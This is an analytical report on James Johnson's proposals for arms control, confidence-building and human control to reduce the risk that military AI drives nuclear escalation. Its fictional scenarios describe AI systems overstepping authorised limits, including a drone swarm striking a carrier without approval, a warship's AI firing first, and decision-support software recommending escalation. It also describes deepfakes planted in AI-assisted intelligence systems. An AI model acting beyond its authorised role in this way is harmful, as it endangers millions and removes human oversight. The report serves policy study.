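# James Johnson's proposals for arms control and confidence-building on AI and nuclear weapons

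## What danger are Johnson's proposals meant to reduce?

James Johnson, a scholar of strategic studies, has argued since 2020 that military artificial intelligence (AI) raises the risk of nuclear war, mainly because it gives leaders less time to decide in a crisis and distorts what they believe. To lower that risk, he has proposed agreements between nuclear powers and safeguards within each of them.

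Three of Johnson's books deal with military AI. *Artificial intelligence and the future of warfare* (2021) examines what AI-equipped weapons mean for stability between the United States and China. *AI and the Bomb* (2023) applies ideas from Cold War nuclear theory to AI, according to *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence*, an account of his talk on the book by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit. *The AI commander* (2024) is about the people who fight alongside machines and the ethical problems they face. A forthcoming book, *Machines at the Brink*, covers decision-support systems, which are software that assesses a situation and recommends actions while a human formally decides.

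### Four terms

Strategic stability is a situation in which no nuclear power has an incentive to strike first. In his 2020 article *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, Johnson uses roughly this definition, though he grants that scholars have never agreed on one. Stability depends on the ability to retaliate. If a country's submarines and mobile missiles would survive a surprise attack, its enemy gains little by attacking, and its own leaders can wait when an alarm sounds. If those leaders suspect that an enemy could find and destroy the weapons, they may fire early to avoid losing them.

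Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures through which governments warn, order and restrain their nuclear forces. NC3 must keep the weapons always ready for a legitimate order while ensuring that nobody can ever use them by accident or without authority, and these two demands are in tension.

Arms control means agreed limits, binding or not, on weapons or on how states use them, such as a ceiling on warheads or a promise not to attack another country's warning satellites. Confidence-building measures are less demanding. They reduce rivals' mistrust without requiring a state to give up any weapons, for example by having it give notice of a missile test, exchange data or invite observers.

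### How AI raises the risk, in Johnson's account

In *Artificial Intelligence*, another 2020 article, Johnson describes AI as a force multiplier for trends that the computer revolution had already started: faster war, less time for decisions, and nuclear and conventional systems that share the same equipment. He writes that these trends would probably have appeared without AI, and he does not expect AI by itself to upset the nuclear balance. He therefore focuses mostly on conventional weapons, such as drone swarms and hypersonic missiles, which AI could make better at threatening nuclear forces. So a government could keep AI out of its launch procedures entirely and still face much of the danger he describes.

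Johnson's reasoning starts with speed. Reacting faster gives a side an advantage in missile defence and cyber operations, so militaries automate them, and combat may then become too fast for commanders to follow. Johnson compares this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms amplified a fall that took about a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. States at war, unlike financial markets, have no authority over them that can impose fail-safes. The comparison is loose in one respect, since the trading algorithms placed their own orders, whereas people approve the attacks in Johnson's best-known war scenario. He adds that fear of a faster enemy may tempt countries with vulnerable arsenals to automate their own retaliation, and names China, North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps Russia.

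His Cold War precedent is more apt. The Soviet Union built a computer program, VRYAN, to warn its leaders of an American first strike. Even without AI or machine speed, the program's biased data produced results that deepened the Kremlin's fear that Washington was seeking the ability to win a nuclear war by striking first.

Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, or of the systems that serve them, so that an attack on one looks like an attack on the other. It can easily cause inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, takes his framework for this from the political scientist Barry Posen, who traced such escalation to three causes: the security dilemma, in which a state's defensive preparations look threatening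 to its neighbours; the confusion of war; and military doctrines that favour the offensive. Johnson argues that AI aggravates the security dilemma in particular, because each side reacts faster to the other and has less time to back down.

*Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) describes a scenario in which this might happen. China invades Taiwan, and a swarm of Chinese drones that has lost contact with its controllers attacks an American aircraft carrier without human approval. The United States responds with what it intends as a limited conventional strike, but it hits Yulin Naval Base on Hainan Island, home of China's nuclear missile submarines. China concludes that the United States is targeting its nuclear deterrent. It attacks US bases in Japan and Guam and detonates a nuclear device at high altitude near Hawaii as a warning. The AI-enabled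 drone attack starts the escalation, but the decisive mistake is the American choice of target, which the United States could have made without using AI.

A weapon can also frighten a rival without working. Johnson's example is *Sea Hunter*, an uncrewed American ship for tracking submarines. Some experts think that large numbers of such craft could expose the submarines on which nuclear retaliation depends. Others answer that the sensors would probably miss a deeply submerged boat, that batteries limit their range, and that the ocean is too big. Johnson leaves the dispute open because the belief that submarines could be exposed would be enough to create distrust, especially in the weaker of two rivals. *In the AI age, the world must work together* (Johnson, 2021) cites a real incident, China's seizure of a US undersea drone in 2016, as a sign of how ambiguous new technology can lead to escalation,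 but the seizure led only to a diplomatic stand-off.

Some of these dangers arise when AI fails and others when it works, and Johnson does not always distinguish between them. In 2020 he relied on examples of errors AI made at the time, including a program that mistook a baby's toothbrush for a baseball bat. Models have improved enormously since then, but better models would not solve entanglement, and a sensor that could actually find submarines would threaten a country's ability to retaliate more than one that only seemed to. Errors caused by differences between peacetime and crisis data may also persist. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies these differences as a key obstacle to using AI in nuclear decisions. It also notes that the US Patriot missile defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 with human operators in the loop.

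### Outsiders who start a war

The dangers described so far arise between two rivals, but Johnson also considers catalytic nuclear war, in which a third party's actions set off a nuclear war between two states. The usual fear in the Cold War was that a small nuclear power would deliberately draw in the United States and the Soviet Union, which never happened. In *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, Johnson (2021) acknowledges that many consider the idea unworkable, but argues that digital tools have revived it, since a group that cannot build a bomb might still provoke a country that has one.

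In a shorter version for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, Johnson describes how deception could start a war between nuclear rivals. A government hires hackers to make a fake video in which a country's commanders plot a surprise attack. The hackers slip it into the AI-assisted intelligence systems of that country's nuclear rival. The rival strikes first, and the victim, which had planned no attack, sees the strike as unprovoked and retaliates. In a variant, a cyberattack hits both states at once and is arranged so that each blames the other. Johnson allows that these scenarios could end better if software exposed the forgery or officials reassured each other through a back channel.

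Johnson gives a real example from 2016, when a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then said the story was fictitious. The forgery was crude but still drew a response from a defence minister, although a public warning is much less serious than an order to launch. Johnson also concedes that attacking early-warning satellites or radars would probably be beyond the means of less sophisticated groups, at least until AI makes such attacks easier.

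### The "flash war" over Taiwan

Johnson brings much of this together in a fictional story that he has published several times. The story opens *AI and the Bomb*, according to *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of the book in Arms Control Today. Johnson tells it minute by minute in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022).

Johnson's scenario is set in 2025, when relations across the Taiwan Strait are bad. The United States and China rush AI decision-support systems into service before they have finished testing them. The American system, the Strategic Prediction & Recommendation System (SPRS), was meant for non-lethal work such as logistics and energy management. The Chinese system is called the Strategic & Intelligence Advisory System (SIAS). The day before the crisis, Taiwan's president receives a delegation from Washington.

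| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:30 | A Taiwanese coast guard boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel on a spying mission in Taiwan's waters and sinks it. |
| 06:50 | Bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations push the incident past a threshold that Beijing had set in advance. |
| 07:15 | Cyber intrusions against US and Taiwanese military systems surge, and China's mobile nuclear launchers make suspicious movements. |
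| 07:20 | SPRS classes these events as an impending major threat and recommends a show of force. |
| 07:25 | The White House authorises an autonomous bomber flight over the Strait. |
| 07:35 | SIAS reports heavier traffic between US commanders in the Pacific and the Pentagon. |
| 07:40 | SIAS raises the threat level for a pre-emptive American strike. |
| 07:45 | SIAS advises a limited conventional strike on US forces, including the air base on Guam. |
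| 07:50 | Chinese military leaders authorise it. |
| 07:55 | SPRS warns of the attack and recommends an immediate limited nuclear strike. |

A limited nuclear exchange follows and millions die. Neither side has used fully autonomous weapons, and leaders in both capitals authorised the attacks. But the software interpreted events in a way that made attacking look prudent, and leaders twice acted on its advice within five minutes. Each side's precautions also looked threatening to the other. The extra American radio traffic that alarmed SIAS, for example, may well have come from the bomber flight that SPRS had prompted. Afterwards the designers cannot explain what the systems recommended or why, and nobody has kept usable logs.

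The details of the scenario differ between versions. In the 2022 text, the collision happens on 14 June but the leaders authorise the nuclear exchange on 12 December, which cannot be right for a war that lasts hours. The 2024 article moves the year to 2030 but keeps the clock times and both dates. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025), a policy note for an international commission on military AI, makes larger changes. The war is again in 2030 but now takes 48 hours, and China's AI systems face Taiwan's instead of America's. Some missile batteries deploy automatically. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and Johnson does not explain how a second nuclear power enters the fight. The longer timetable matters more than the error in the dates, because two days leave time for telephone calls between capitals that 85 minutes hardly allow.

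None of these versions is evidence of how likely such a war is. Johnson writes that his scenarios serve to "illustrate and test (not predict or prove)" assumptions, and he admits that such fiction relies on unfalsifiable hypotheses and can turn out contrived. No AI-enabled war between nuclear powers has taken place, so the scenarios cannot be checked against a real one. Yet in the 2024 article he concludes that he has found support for one theory of escalation over another. The method cannot justify that conclusion, because the author of a story chooses every step that leads to its ending. The policy note cites firmer evidence, a Taiwan wargame by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It found that escalation could spiral quickly as the two sides crossed red lines they did not know about.

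The story also depends on leaders who follow the software's advice. Johnson (2026) has since argued in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* that a leader's way of thinking matters as much as the machine. Flexible and doctrinaire leaders would differ in whether they trusted, questioned or overrode the same advice. If the leader in either capital had been more sceptical, the crisis might have ended at 07:25.

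### The case that AI steadies deterrence

Several experts expect the opposite effect. They argue that AI in NC3 could help commanders manage the overload of data and see more accurately what an enemy is doing. Johnson agrees with much of this. In his 2022 article, he writes that machine learning could sift intelligence well enough to give leaders more time to decide. Uncrewed craft that stay out for long periods could make nuclear forces harder to destroy, and a country that trusts its forces to survive has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. He thinks this could matter most between unequal rivals, such as India and Pakistan or the United States and China. AI could also help defend nuclear systems against hackers. In 2020, he suggested that even the uncertainty AI creates might make an adversary more cautious. He ended his 2023 talk for NTI on AI's capacity to reduce human error.

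Johnson doubts that better intelligence would steady rivals in practice. He argued in 2020 that it would do so only if both sides had equal access to it, trusted its accuracy, and meant no harm. A system that detects preparations for a nuclear strike also helps a commander to pre-empt them, and Johnson's 2022 article lists that use among the improvements that could give leaders more time. His best argument, which he borrowed in 2024 from the political scientist Robert Jervis, is that better brakes do not make the game of Chicken safer, because the drivers go faster until they are as frightened as before. If that holds for nuclear crises, governments with better warning would offset the added safety by making bolder threats. The argument is weaker against nuclear forces that can survive a first strike, because they reduce the pressure to fire first however boldly a government behaves.

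## What does Johnson want nuclear powers to agree on and tell each other?

Johnson gives his fullest list of remedies at the end of his article *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* (Johnson, 2020). He wants the great powers to set common rules for military AI, tell each other more about what they are building, and discuss how a war between them might escalate. He also suggests two bans. Most of these proposals are only a sentence or two long and some appear only in footnotes, so the reader often has to work out how they would make war less likely.

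### Common rules and openness

Johnson's broadest proposal is an international framework for "governance, norms, regulation, and transparency" in developing and deploying military AI. He wants it to cover both present and future systems, and even what engineers build into the algorithms. Johnson made the same appeal almost word for word in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*.

Johnson's discussion of automated retaliation gives the best reason for openness. A government might automate part of its nuclear response to convince an enemy that any attack would bring nuclear retaliation. The threat deters only if the enemy knows about it, and Johnson doubts that a state could demonstrate such a system before a crisis. He borrows an image from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, in which a driver in a game of Chicken tears out the steering wheel. Unless the other driver sees the wheel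 thrown out of the window, he keeps coming and expects a swerve that is no longer possible. Governments could avoid that mistake by telling each other in peacetime which decisions they had handed to machines. But openness would also make automation a more effective threat, and so more tempting.

Rivals could also tell each other whether they have set their warning systems mainly to avoid missing an attack or to avoid false alarms. According to Johnson, Chinese planners worry most about missing a real attack, because they fear that their early-warning network could not cope with an American first strike. The United States generally worries more about false alarms. If American commanders knew that Chinese systems were set to accept more false alarms, they would have a reason to avoid ambiguous moves, such as flying bombers near China during a crisis.

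Johnson expects resistance from governments that think a weapon will lose its deterrent value once a rival understands it. There is a stronger objection in his own account of cyberattacks, which describes how an attacker could exploit blind spots in a neural network and alter its data without the operator or the software detecting it. A state that explained its warning software in detail would help an attacker find those blind spots. Disclosing what a system is authorized to do would be safer than disclosing how it works, but Johnson does not draw this distinction.

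Johnson puts more hope in norms than in formal treaties, which take so long to negotiate and ratify that the technology may overtake them. He cites a 1968 NATO conference on software at Garmisch and the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA as evidence that people can agree on rules for risky technology. These are weak precedents, since rival governments did not negotiate over weapons at either. A better precedent is the 2015 agreement in which the United States and China promised not to steal intellectual property through cyberspace. Johnson notes that Chinese cyberespionage in the United States subsided immediately afterwards, although people dispute how well China kept its word. This suggests that a promise that is hard to check may still change behaviour for a while, but stolen trade secrets matter far less to a government than the ability to disable an enemy's nuclear command.

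### Armed drones and the Vienna Document

Johnson makes his most concrete proposal in a footnote, where he suggests adding uncrewed combat aircraft to Annex III of the Vienna Document of 2011, alongside crewed combat aircraft and helicopters. The document is a set of confidence-building measures under the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members exchange information about their conventional forces. Johnson thinks several of its other measures could suit lethal autonomous weapons: visits to airbases, demonstrations of new types of weapon, advance notice of certain military activities, and invitations to observe them.

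In practice, a country that bought a new armed drone would declare it, show it to foreign officers and let them visit the base. It would also tell its neighbours in advance the dates of any large exercise with a drone swarm. A neighbour that then saw the swarm on radar could match it to the announcement instead of wondering whether an attack had begun. These measures fit Johnson's argument because he thinks much of the nuclear danger comes from conventional weapons.

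The Vienna Document would do little to prevent the war he worries about most, however. China, India and Pakistan do not belong to the OSCE, and Johnson does not say whether he wants a similar arrangement in Asia. A visit to an airbase also reveals more about an aircraft than about its software. A drone that flies under remote control might choose its own targets after a software update.

### Talks about escalation

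Johnson proposes that the United States and China reconvene their Strategic Stability Dialogue, which stood suspended in 2020, possibly with Russia. He gives it four topics:

- the effects of integrating AI with military capabilities, including nuclear ones;
- the danger that autonomous weapons and AI-equipped weapons for attacking nuclear forces could upset deterrence;
- ways to reduce the risk of inadvertent or accidental nuclear escalation;
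- joint research on what AI means for international security and safety.

Johnson also considers it critical that the participants acknowledge their differences over nuclear doctrine, crisis management and escalation, and clarify them where possible. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, American defence experts worry more about a small conventional war turning nuclear than about controlling a nuclear war once it has started. Johnson finds roughly the reverse among Chinese analysts, who doubt that a limited nuclear war would stay limited but trust China's no-first-use pledge to keep a conventional war from going nuclear. China might therefore take actions in a conventional war that seem safe to its leaders but alarming to Washington. The United States might also underestimate how heavily China would retaliate against a small nuclear strike.

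Johnson's own writing from 2020 shows how uncertain these judgements are. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, he says that China's operational doctrine contains no plans for limited nuclear war. But in a footnote to *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, he lists Russia, Pakistan "and perhaps China" among states that have reportedly indicated they might use limited nuclear strikes to end a conventional war they were losing. If a specialist on the two militaries can read the evidence both ways, a commander in a crisis could too, which is a good reason to ask the Chinese directly. Their answer would not settle the matter, since governments have reason to describe their plans in whatever way deters best. But detailed questions over several years might show which assumptions each side's planners really use.

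Johnson also writes that confidence-building can succeed only if all parties have benign intentions. That condition is too strict because, taken literally, it would limit such measures to countries that hardly need them. The United States and the Soviet Union didn't trust each other's intentions when they set up their hotline in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. They needed only a shared wish to avoid a war by mistake.

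If official talks fail, Johnson suggests Track 1.5 dialogue, between officials and outside experts, or Track 2 dialogue, between non-officials only. He expects differences in doctrine and the many civilian uses of AI to make a formal agreement on military AI unlikely. Unofficial talks on cybersecurity and nuclear stability already existed, and he suggests adding AI to them. Participants in such talks can test an idea without committing their governments to it. He admits that nobody knows how much these talks improve policy.

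In *AI and the Bomb*, Johnson also recommends partnerships with commercial AI developers to explore ways of reducing nuclear risk, according to the review in Arms Control Today. Companies now own much of the relevant data and many of the capabilities, and Johnson argues that states increasingly fear what private firms, as well as other governments, might do. Talks between defence ministries alone would not address the concerns about firms.

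### Two bans, and a wider one

In the 2020 article, Johnson gives two bans as examples of arrangements he thinks great powers might find mutually beneficial. One would forbid developing or deploying malicious software that targets an adversary's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and the other would forbid using AI to authorise the launch of nuclear weapons.

The case for banning attacks on NC3 is that espionage is hard to tell from preparation for war. If technicians find foreign software in their country's early-warning network, it may only copy data, but Johnson points out that they may fear it also contains a "kill switch" that could blind the network later. If they find it during a crisis, their leaders may conclude that an attack is coming and put nuclear forces on alert. A ban that states obeyed would make such discoveries rarer. It would not bind the hackers and terrorists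 in Johnson's scenarios of catalytic war, although governments might agree to stop them from operating on their territory.

States would give up a lot under this ban. Disrupting an enemy's command network is valuable in war, and because of entanglement, the same satellites and links often serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Promising to leave them alone would therefore protect much of the enemy's conventional military too. Johnson seems to recognise this problem. Shortly after proposing the ban, he calls the chance that Washington and Beijing or Moscow would accept limits on technology that targets their NC3 "remote". He also doubts that anyone could verify either ban, but he still thinks an informal understanding would be worth exploring.

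Governments could accept the ban on AI-authorised launches much more easily because they say they do not want such launches. In an article for War on the Rocks, an American online magazine on defence, Johnson writes that nuclear powers already agree that automating retaliation is not worth the risk of an accidental nuclear exchange. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, argues that President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, found it easy to agree that AI should not decide on nuclear launches because neither would ever have considered it.

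That is a fair criticism of the ban's immediate value. It may be less fair over the longer term, because Johnson worries that a government with a vulnerable arsenal could change its mind, and a promise made in advance would make that politically harder. The larger weakness is that the ban would not have prevented the "flash war" he describes, in which people authorised every attack on the advice of software.

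*AI and the Bomb* contains a much wider proposal. According to the book's reviewer in Arms Control Today, Johnson suggests banning "AI enhancements to nuclear deterrence capabilities" as a possible first step. Read broadly, this would cover early warning, targeting and nuclear decision-support systems, so it might cover the advice that leads to war in his scenario. It would also forbid uses that he thinks could make deterrence safer, such as detecting intruders in nuclear networks. The proposal is hard to reconcile with his 2023 talk on the same book, in which, according to NTI, he argued against simply regulating in ways that dampen the benefits of AI. Even the widest ban on AI in nuclear forces would not cover conventional drone swarms and submarine-hunting craft.

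Another footnote in the 2020 article lists measures unrelated to AI: fewer nuclear weapons, forces taken off high alert, warheads stored apart from their missiles, smaller arsenals intended only for deterrence, and pledges of no first use. Some of these might help more than the bans. If a country needs hours to prepare its missiles, its leaders have less reason to act on a computer's advice within five minutes. But in a crisis, both sides might race to put their warheads back on their missiles, and each would see the other doing it. Johnson does not discuss this trade-off.

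### What the 2025 policy note adds

In his April 2025 policy note, Johnson returns to agreements between states and calls for internationally recognised safety standards for military AI, along with clear protocols on the roles of people and machines. The standards would require systems to be robust, reliable and understandable to their operators under varied conditions. If rivals met the same standards, each could worry less that the other's software would malfunction and start a war. But Johnson does not say who would write the standards or how a government could show that it had met them without exposing secret systems.

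He also wants to extend existing arms control agreements to autonomous weapons and "AI-enhanced command structures", with terms that explicitly restrict fully autonomous systems in nuclear operations. This goes beyond the launch ban of 2020, because nuclear operations include much more than authorising a launch. But the word "fully" weakens the restriction, since a decision-support system with a human at the end of the process would probably remain legal.

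Johnson names no agreement to extend, no countries that should sign and no method of inspection. The 2020 article, though brief, did identify a document and an annex. By April 2025 he had few agreements to choose from. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, recounts that the United States had left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and that Russia had suspended its participation in New START, which limits the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. China had belonged to neither treaty.

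The note's best new idea is that rivals should hold joint wargames and train together for crises. For example, officers from two countries could play through a collision at sea and see when each side's software raised its threat level. They might also discover red lines that neither government had announced. Militaries would probably use substitute software instead of their real warning systems, so the players would learn less about the machines. They could still learn how the other side's officers interpret a warning and whom they call before acting on it.

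Since then Johnson has written more about the people who use the software than about treaties. In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (Johnson, 2026), he proposes mandatory ways to override decision-support systems, and tools and training to help users judge how far to trust them. A state could adopt all of these on its own. His August 2026 article on leaders' thinking styles is more relevant to diplomacy, because he also considers how differences in style affect signalling between rivals. A flexible leader might take a pause in military movements as an offer to negotiate, while a doctrinaire one might see it as a trick. If so, governments would need to know something about the people reading their signals as well as the software processing them.

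### Messages in a crisis

Johnson offers surprisingly little detail on how governments should communicate once a crisis has begun, given how much of his theory depends on misread signals. In one scenario from 2020, someone posts false information online about the movement of a country's mobile nuclear launchers. Johnson notes that the country could reassure its rival through a back channel or formal diplomacy. He also asks, but does not answer, whether a third party could provide the real-time status of nuclear forces as an independent reference for early-warning systems, and who would create and verify such a service.

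The third-party idea is hard to reconcile with deterrence. Mobile launchers survive because an enemy does not know where they are, so a service that tracked them would make them easier to destroy. The service could perhaps report only whether forces were on alert, but it would still have to be very fast. Johnson cites an estimate that operators at the North American Aerospace Defense Command have less than three minutes to assess and confirm the first signs of an attack.

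In the 2025 note, Johnson adds that joint exercises could improve communication protocols. Neither text proposes a particular hotline or specifies who should answer it or what a message should contain. Earlier agreements were much more specific. The 1988 US–Soviet agreement on ballistic missile launches, for instance, required at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. An equivalent for AI might require a government to report that it had lost contact with an armed drone and to give its last known position, course and weapons. Each government would also need a way to confirm that a reassuring call is genuine, because in Johnson's scenarios a forger can imitate a commander's voice, but he does not address this need here.

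### Where the talks stand

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, argues that neither new limits on arsenals nor measures to reduce nuclear risk can make progress without sustained, serious dialogue among the main nuclear powers. It also makes a more specific demand than Johnson does, that military officials from nuclear-armed states report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and on their precautions, with independent audits. The most obvious treaty to which Washington and Moscow could have attached such reports was New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and expired in February 2026.

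The United States and China have made more progress. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government calls it "AI". China's state news agency, Xinhua (2026), reported in *Urgent* that the next round of the dialogue would take place in November.

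The announcement of the channel, which some people have compared to the Cold War "red telephone", left out the details that would make it useful in a military crisis. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. A collision with an uncrewed Chinese vessel, the event that begins Johnson's flash war, might or might not qualify. The quoted passages on the dialogue and channel do not mention nuclear weapons, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the American who concentrated on setting up the channel before the summit. The dialogue could still take up Johnson's four topics, since "risks" is a broad word, but the two governments have not promised to discuss nuclear forces.

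None of these accounts credits Johnson with the agreement. The University of Aberdeen says he advises NATO's Nuclear Planning Group and American, British and EU bodies, including the Pentagon, on AI and nuclear weapons, but it does not say that any of them has adopted his proposals.

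## What does he want each state to do about human control and its own nuclear systems?

Johnson wants people, not machines, to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This human control is often called keeping a human in the loop. He doubts it would be enough to prevent a war, because a person can approve a machine's mistake. So he also wants each nuclear power to make its own systems simpler, better protected and easier to stop, which it can do without a rival's agreement.

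### How much to hand over

Johnson treats delegation to AI as a matter of degree. A government might first use AI to sort satellite images, then to estimate what an enemy intends, and later to suggest responses. It is unlikely to begin by asking software whether to launch a missile. In 2022, he wrote that the question is perhaps less whether nuclear states will adopt AI than "by whom, when, and to what degree".

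In his 2020 article on delegation, Johnson argues that the early steps matter because no sharp line separates AI's tactical effects from its strategic ones. A surveillance program that reports missile launchers moving affects what a president thinks the enemy is about to do, although the program may seem to be only a support tool. One of his examples is RAID, a program from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, that tries to predict an enemy force's goals and movements five hours ahead. In tests between 2004 and 2008, it was faster and more accurate than human planners. A commander who has seen such a program do well would find it hard to overrule, even if its formal role is only to advise.

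This view draws attention to decisions that a rule about launch authority would not cover, but it is harder to turn into policy. Neither article lists the tasks that software may and may not perform, so a government could accept Johnson's argument and still not know which tasks it should not automate.

The American military has already taken some of the early steps. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, called AI and machine learning "integral" to its mission, referring to the analysis of large streams of data (Arms Control Association, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). Scharre and Depp report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

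### Why a person in the loop is not enough

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. According to psychological research Johnson cites, people are slow to trust a machine but trust it more as it proves reliable. They may then keep trusting it when evidence suggests it is wrong. US Army investigators found that automation bias contributed to the Patriot missile crews' attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003.

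Adding a person does not seem to solve the problem. People often put less effort into a shared task than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing, and Johnson reports a similar effect when they share the task with a machine. An officer who assumes that the software has already checked the radar data may look at it less carefully, while the software's designers may be relying on the officer to catch its errors.

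Opaque recommendations and lack of time make checking even harder. Operators can see what goes into a machine-learning system and what comes out, but they may be unable to tell why it made a particular prediction. If it warns of an attack, they may not know whether the warning is based on real missile movements or on a forged report. They could investigate if they had hours, but a leader who has only five minutes has little basis for rejecting the warning except a hunch. Citing his book *The AI commander*, Johnson also warns in his 2025 policy note that operators may misunderstand what a system's output implies, as well as rely on it too much.

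Peter W. Singer, who wrote the AI Frontiers essay on why AI will not start a nuclear war, thinks this underestimates political leaders. He argues that they are too confident in themselves to hand a nuclear decision to a machine or to follow its advice against their own judgement. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. He adds that militaries need AI less for nuclear weapons than for conventional ones, because nuclear targets are usually large and chosen in advance, while conventional forces must find moving targets.

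Singer is persuasive about launch authority, and Johnson mostly agrees with him. Johnson wrote in his 2022 article that AI is unlikely to have a material impact on nuclear command and control, and Singer quotes a closely matching sentence from what he calls a study of the subject. But Singer's argument does not rule out automation bias. In Johnson's "flash war" scenario over Taiwan, the software's output frightens leaders and makes attacking seem sensible, so they are not acting against their own judgement when they follow it.

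A ban on machine launch would not have stopped the leaders in the flash war, who authorised every attack themselves, so that scenario calls for other measures. A rule of human control would matter more in "Operation Island Freedom", another story in the policy note. An American warship's AI mistakes a Chinese reconnaissance swarm for an attack and fires first. China's systems recommend a limited nuclear demonstration, which goes ahead before the human operators fully understand the situation. If both sides had obeyed a rule that also covered conventional weapons, a person would have had to approve the warship's attack.

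### Simpler and separate systems

Johnson ends his 2022 article with the principles that nuclear weapon systems should not be unduly complex, should withstand traditional and digital threats, and should be separate from conventional forces and command systems wherever possible.

A simpler system has fewer ways to fail, and in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang apply the same idea to the replacement of America's ageing nuclear command systems (NC3). They want the new equipment to keep the old layers of human oversight and leave out unnecessary software functions. If the United States had confined its software in the flash war to logistics and the other non-lethal work it was meant for, the White House would not have received the 07:20 advice to make a show of force.

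Keeping nuclear systems simple, however, conflicts with Johnson's wish to keep AI's safety benefits. Guarding networks against hackers, reducing operators' errors and using drones to relay messages when satellites fail would each add software or equipment. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, goes further than Johnson in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, calling it "profoundly wrong" to keep AI out of NC3 because early warning would benefit so much. States could reconcile the two aims by allowing only AI that operators could switch off without losing a vital function. A program that looks for network intruders might meet that condition more easily than one that has replaced the analysts who read the radar.

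Johnson's third principle is a remedy for entanglement. Nuclear forces would, for example, have their own satellites and communication links, so that an attack on the conventional network would not look like an attack on the nuclear one. Johnson thinks this would probably rule out dual-use systems like those in the flash war. An American system limited to conventional operations could not have recommended a nuclear strike at 07:55, but a purely conventional Chinese system could still have recommended the attack on Guam.

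The Pentagon is moving away from separating nuclear and conventional command systems. Klare and Liang note that its plan for linking all its conventional command networks makes integrating them with NC3, where "appropriate", a main line of effort. Separation would mean paying for some equipment twice and might make the purely nuclear satellites easier for an enemy to identify.

Klare and Liang propose a different separation, between the systems that warn of an attack and those that authorise the use of nuclear weapons. A person would have to carry information from one to the other, so a false alarm could not automatically become an order. They call this a firebreak. In the flash war, the American software's warning would have had to go through an officer before it could lead to action. The officer could have compared the warning with other intelligence, but with so little time might simply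 have passed it on.

### Keeping out false information

In 2020, Johnson urged states to harden their nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) systems against hackers and forgers. He suggested software that detects deepfakes, secure hardware, and tools that notice when an outsider is scanning a network for weaknesses. However, he described detection's prospects against deepfakes as "bleak". Even a simple forgery may be dangerous. In one of his examples, fake mobile and social media alerts in 2017 ordered American military personnel to leave South Korea, which could have looked like preparation for war.

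He also asks whether early-warning systems should ignore social media. That might work better than trying to detect every forgery. In the flash war, a Chinese system that ignored online posts would not have counted the bots and deepfakes that inflamed the crisis over the collision at sea, but it would also have missed any true posts. Nor would this approach protect leaders from an angry public that believed the forgeries.

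In his 2023 talk, Johnson recommended authentication codes to make an inadvertent launch less likely, according to NTI. With such codes, a missile crew checks the code sent with an order against one that only an authorised sender could have supplied. Someone who faked a commander's voice would still lack the code. The codes would have made no difference in the flash war, where the orders were genuine, because they confirm who sent an order but not whether the sender had good reason to give it.

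### Making leaders stop and check

Johnson's 2020 article proposes circuit breakers for military AI, similar to those that stock exchanges use to halt trading after a sharp fall. It also proposes other fail-safes and "off-ramps" that would give people a chance to de-escalate. He does not say what should trigger a circuit breaker. A government could, for instance, impose a pause whenever software recommended attacking another nuclear power. If China had waited an hour after receiving such advice at 07:45, someone might have telephoned Washington to ask about the bomber.

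In September 2026, the Arms Control Association proposed something similar, "automated firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Unlike the 2024 firebreak, which depends on a person, these would be built into the command system. Their designers would have the difficult task of specifying in advance which actions were escalatory. For example, the American software recommended the bomber flight to deter China.

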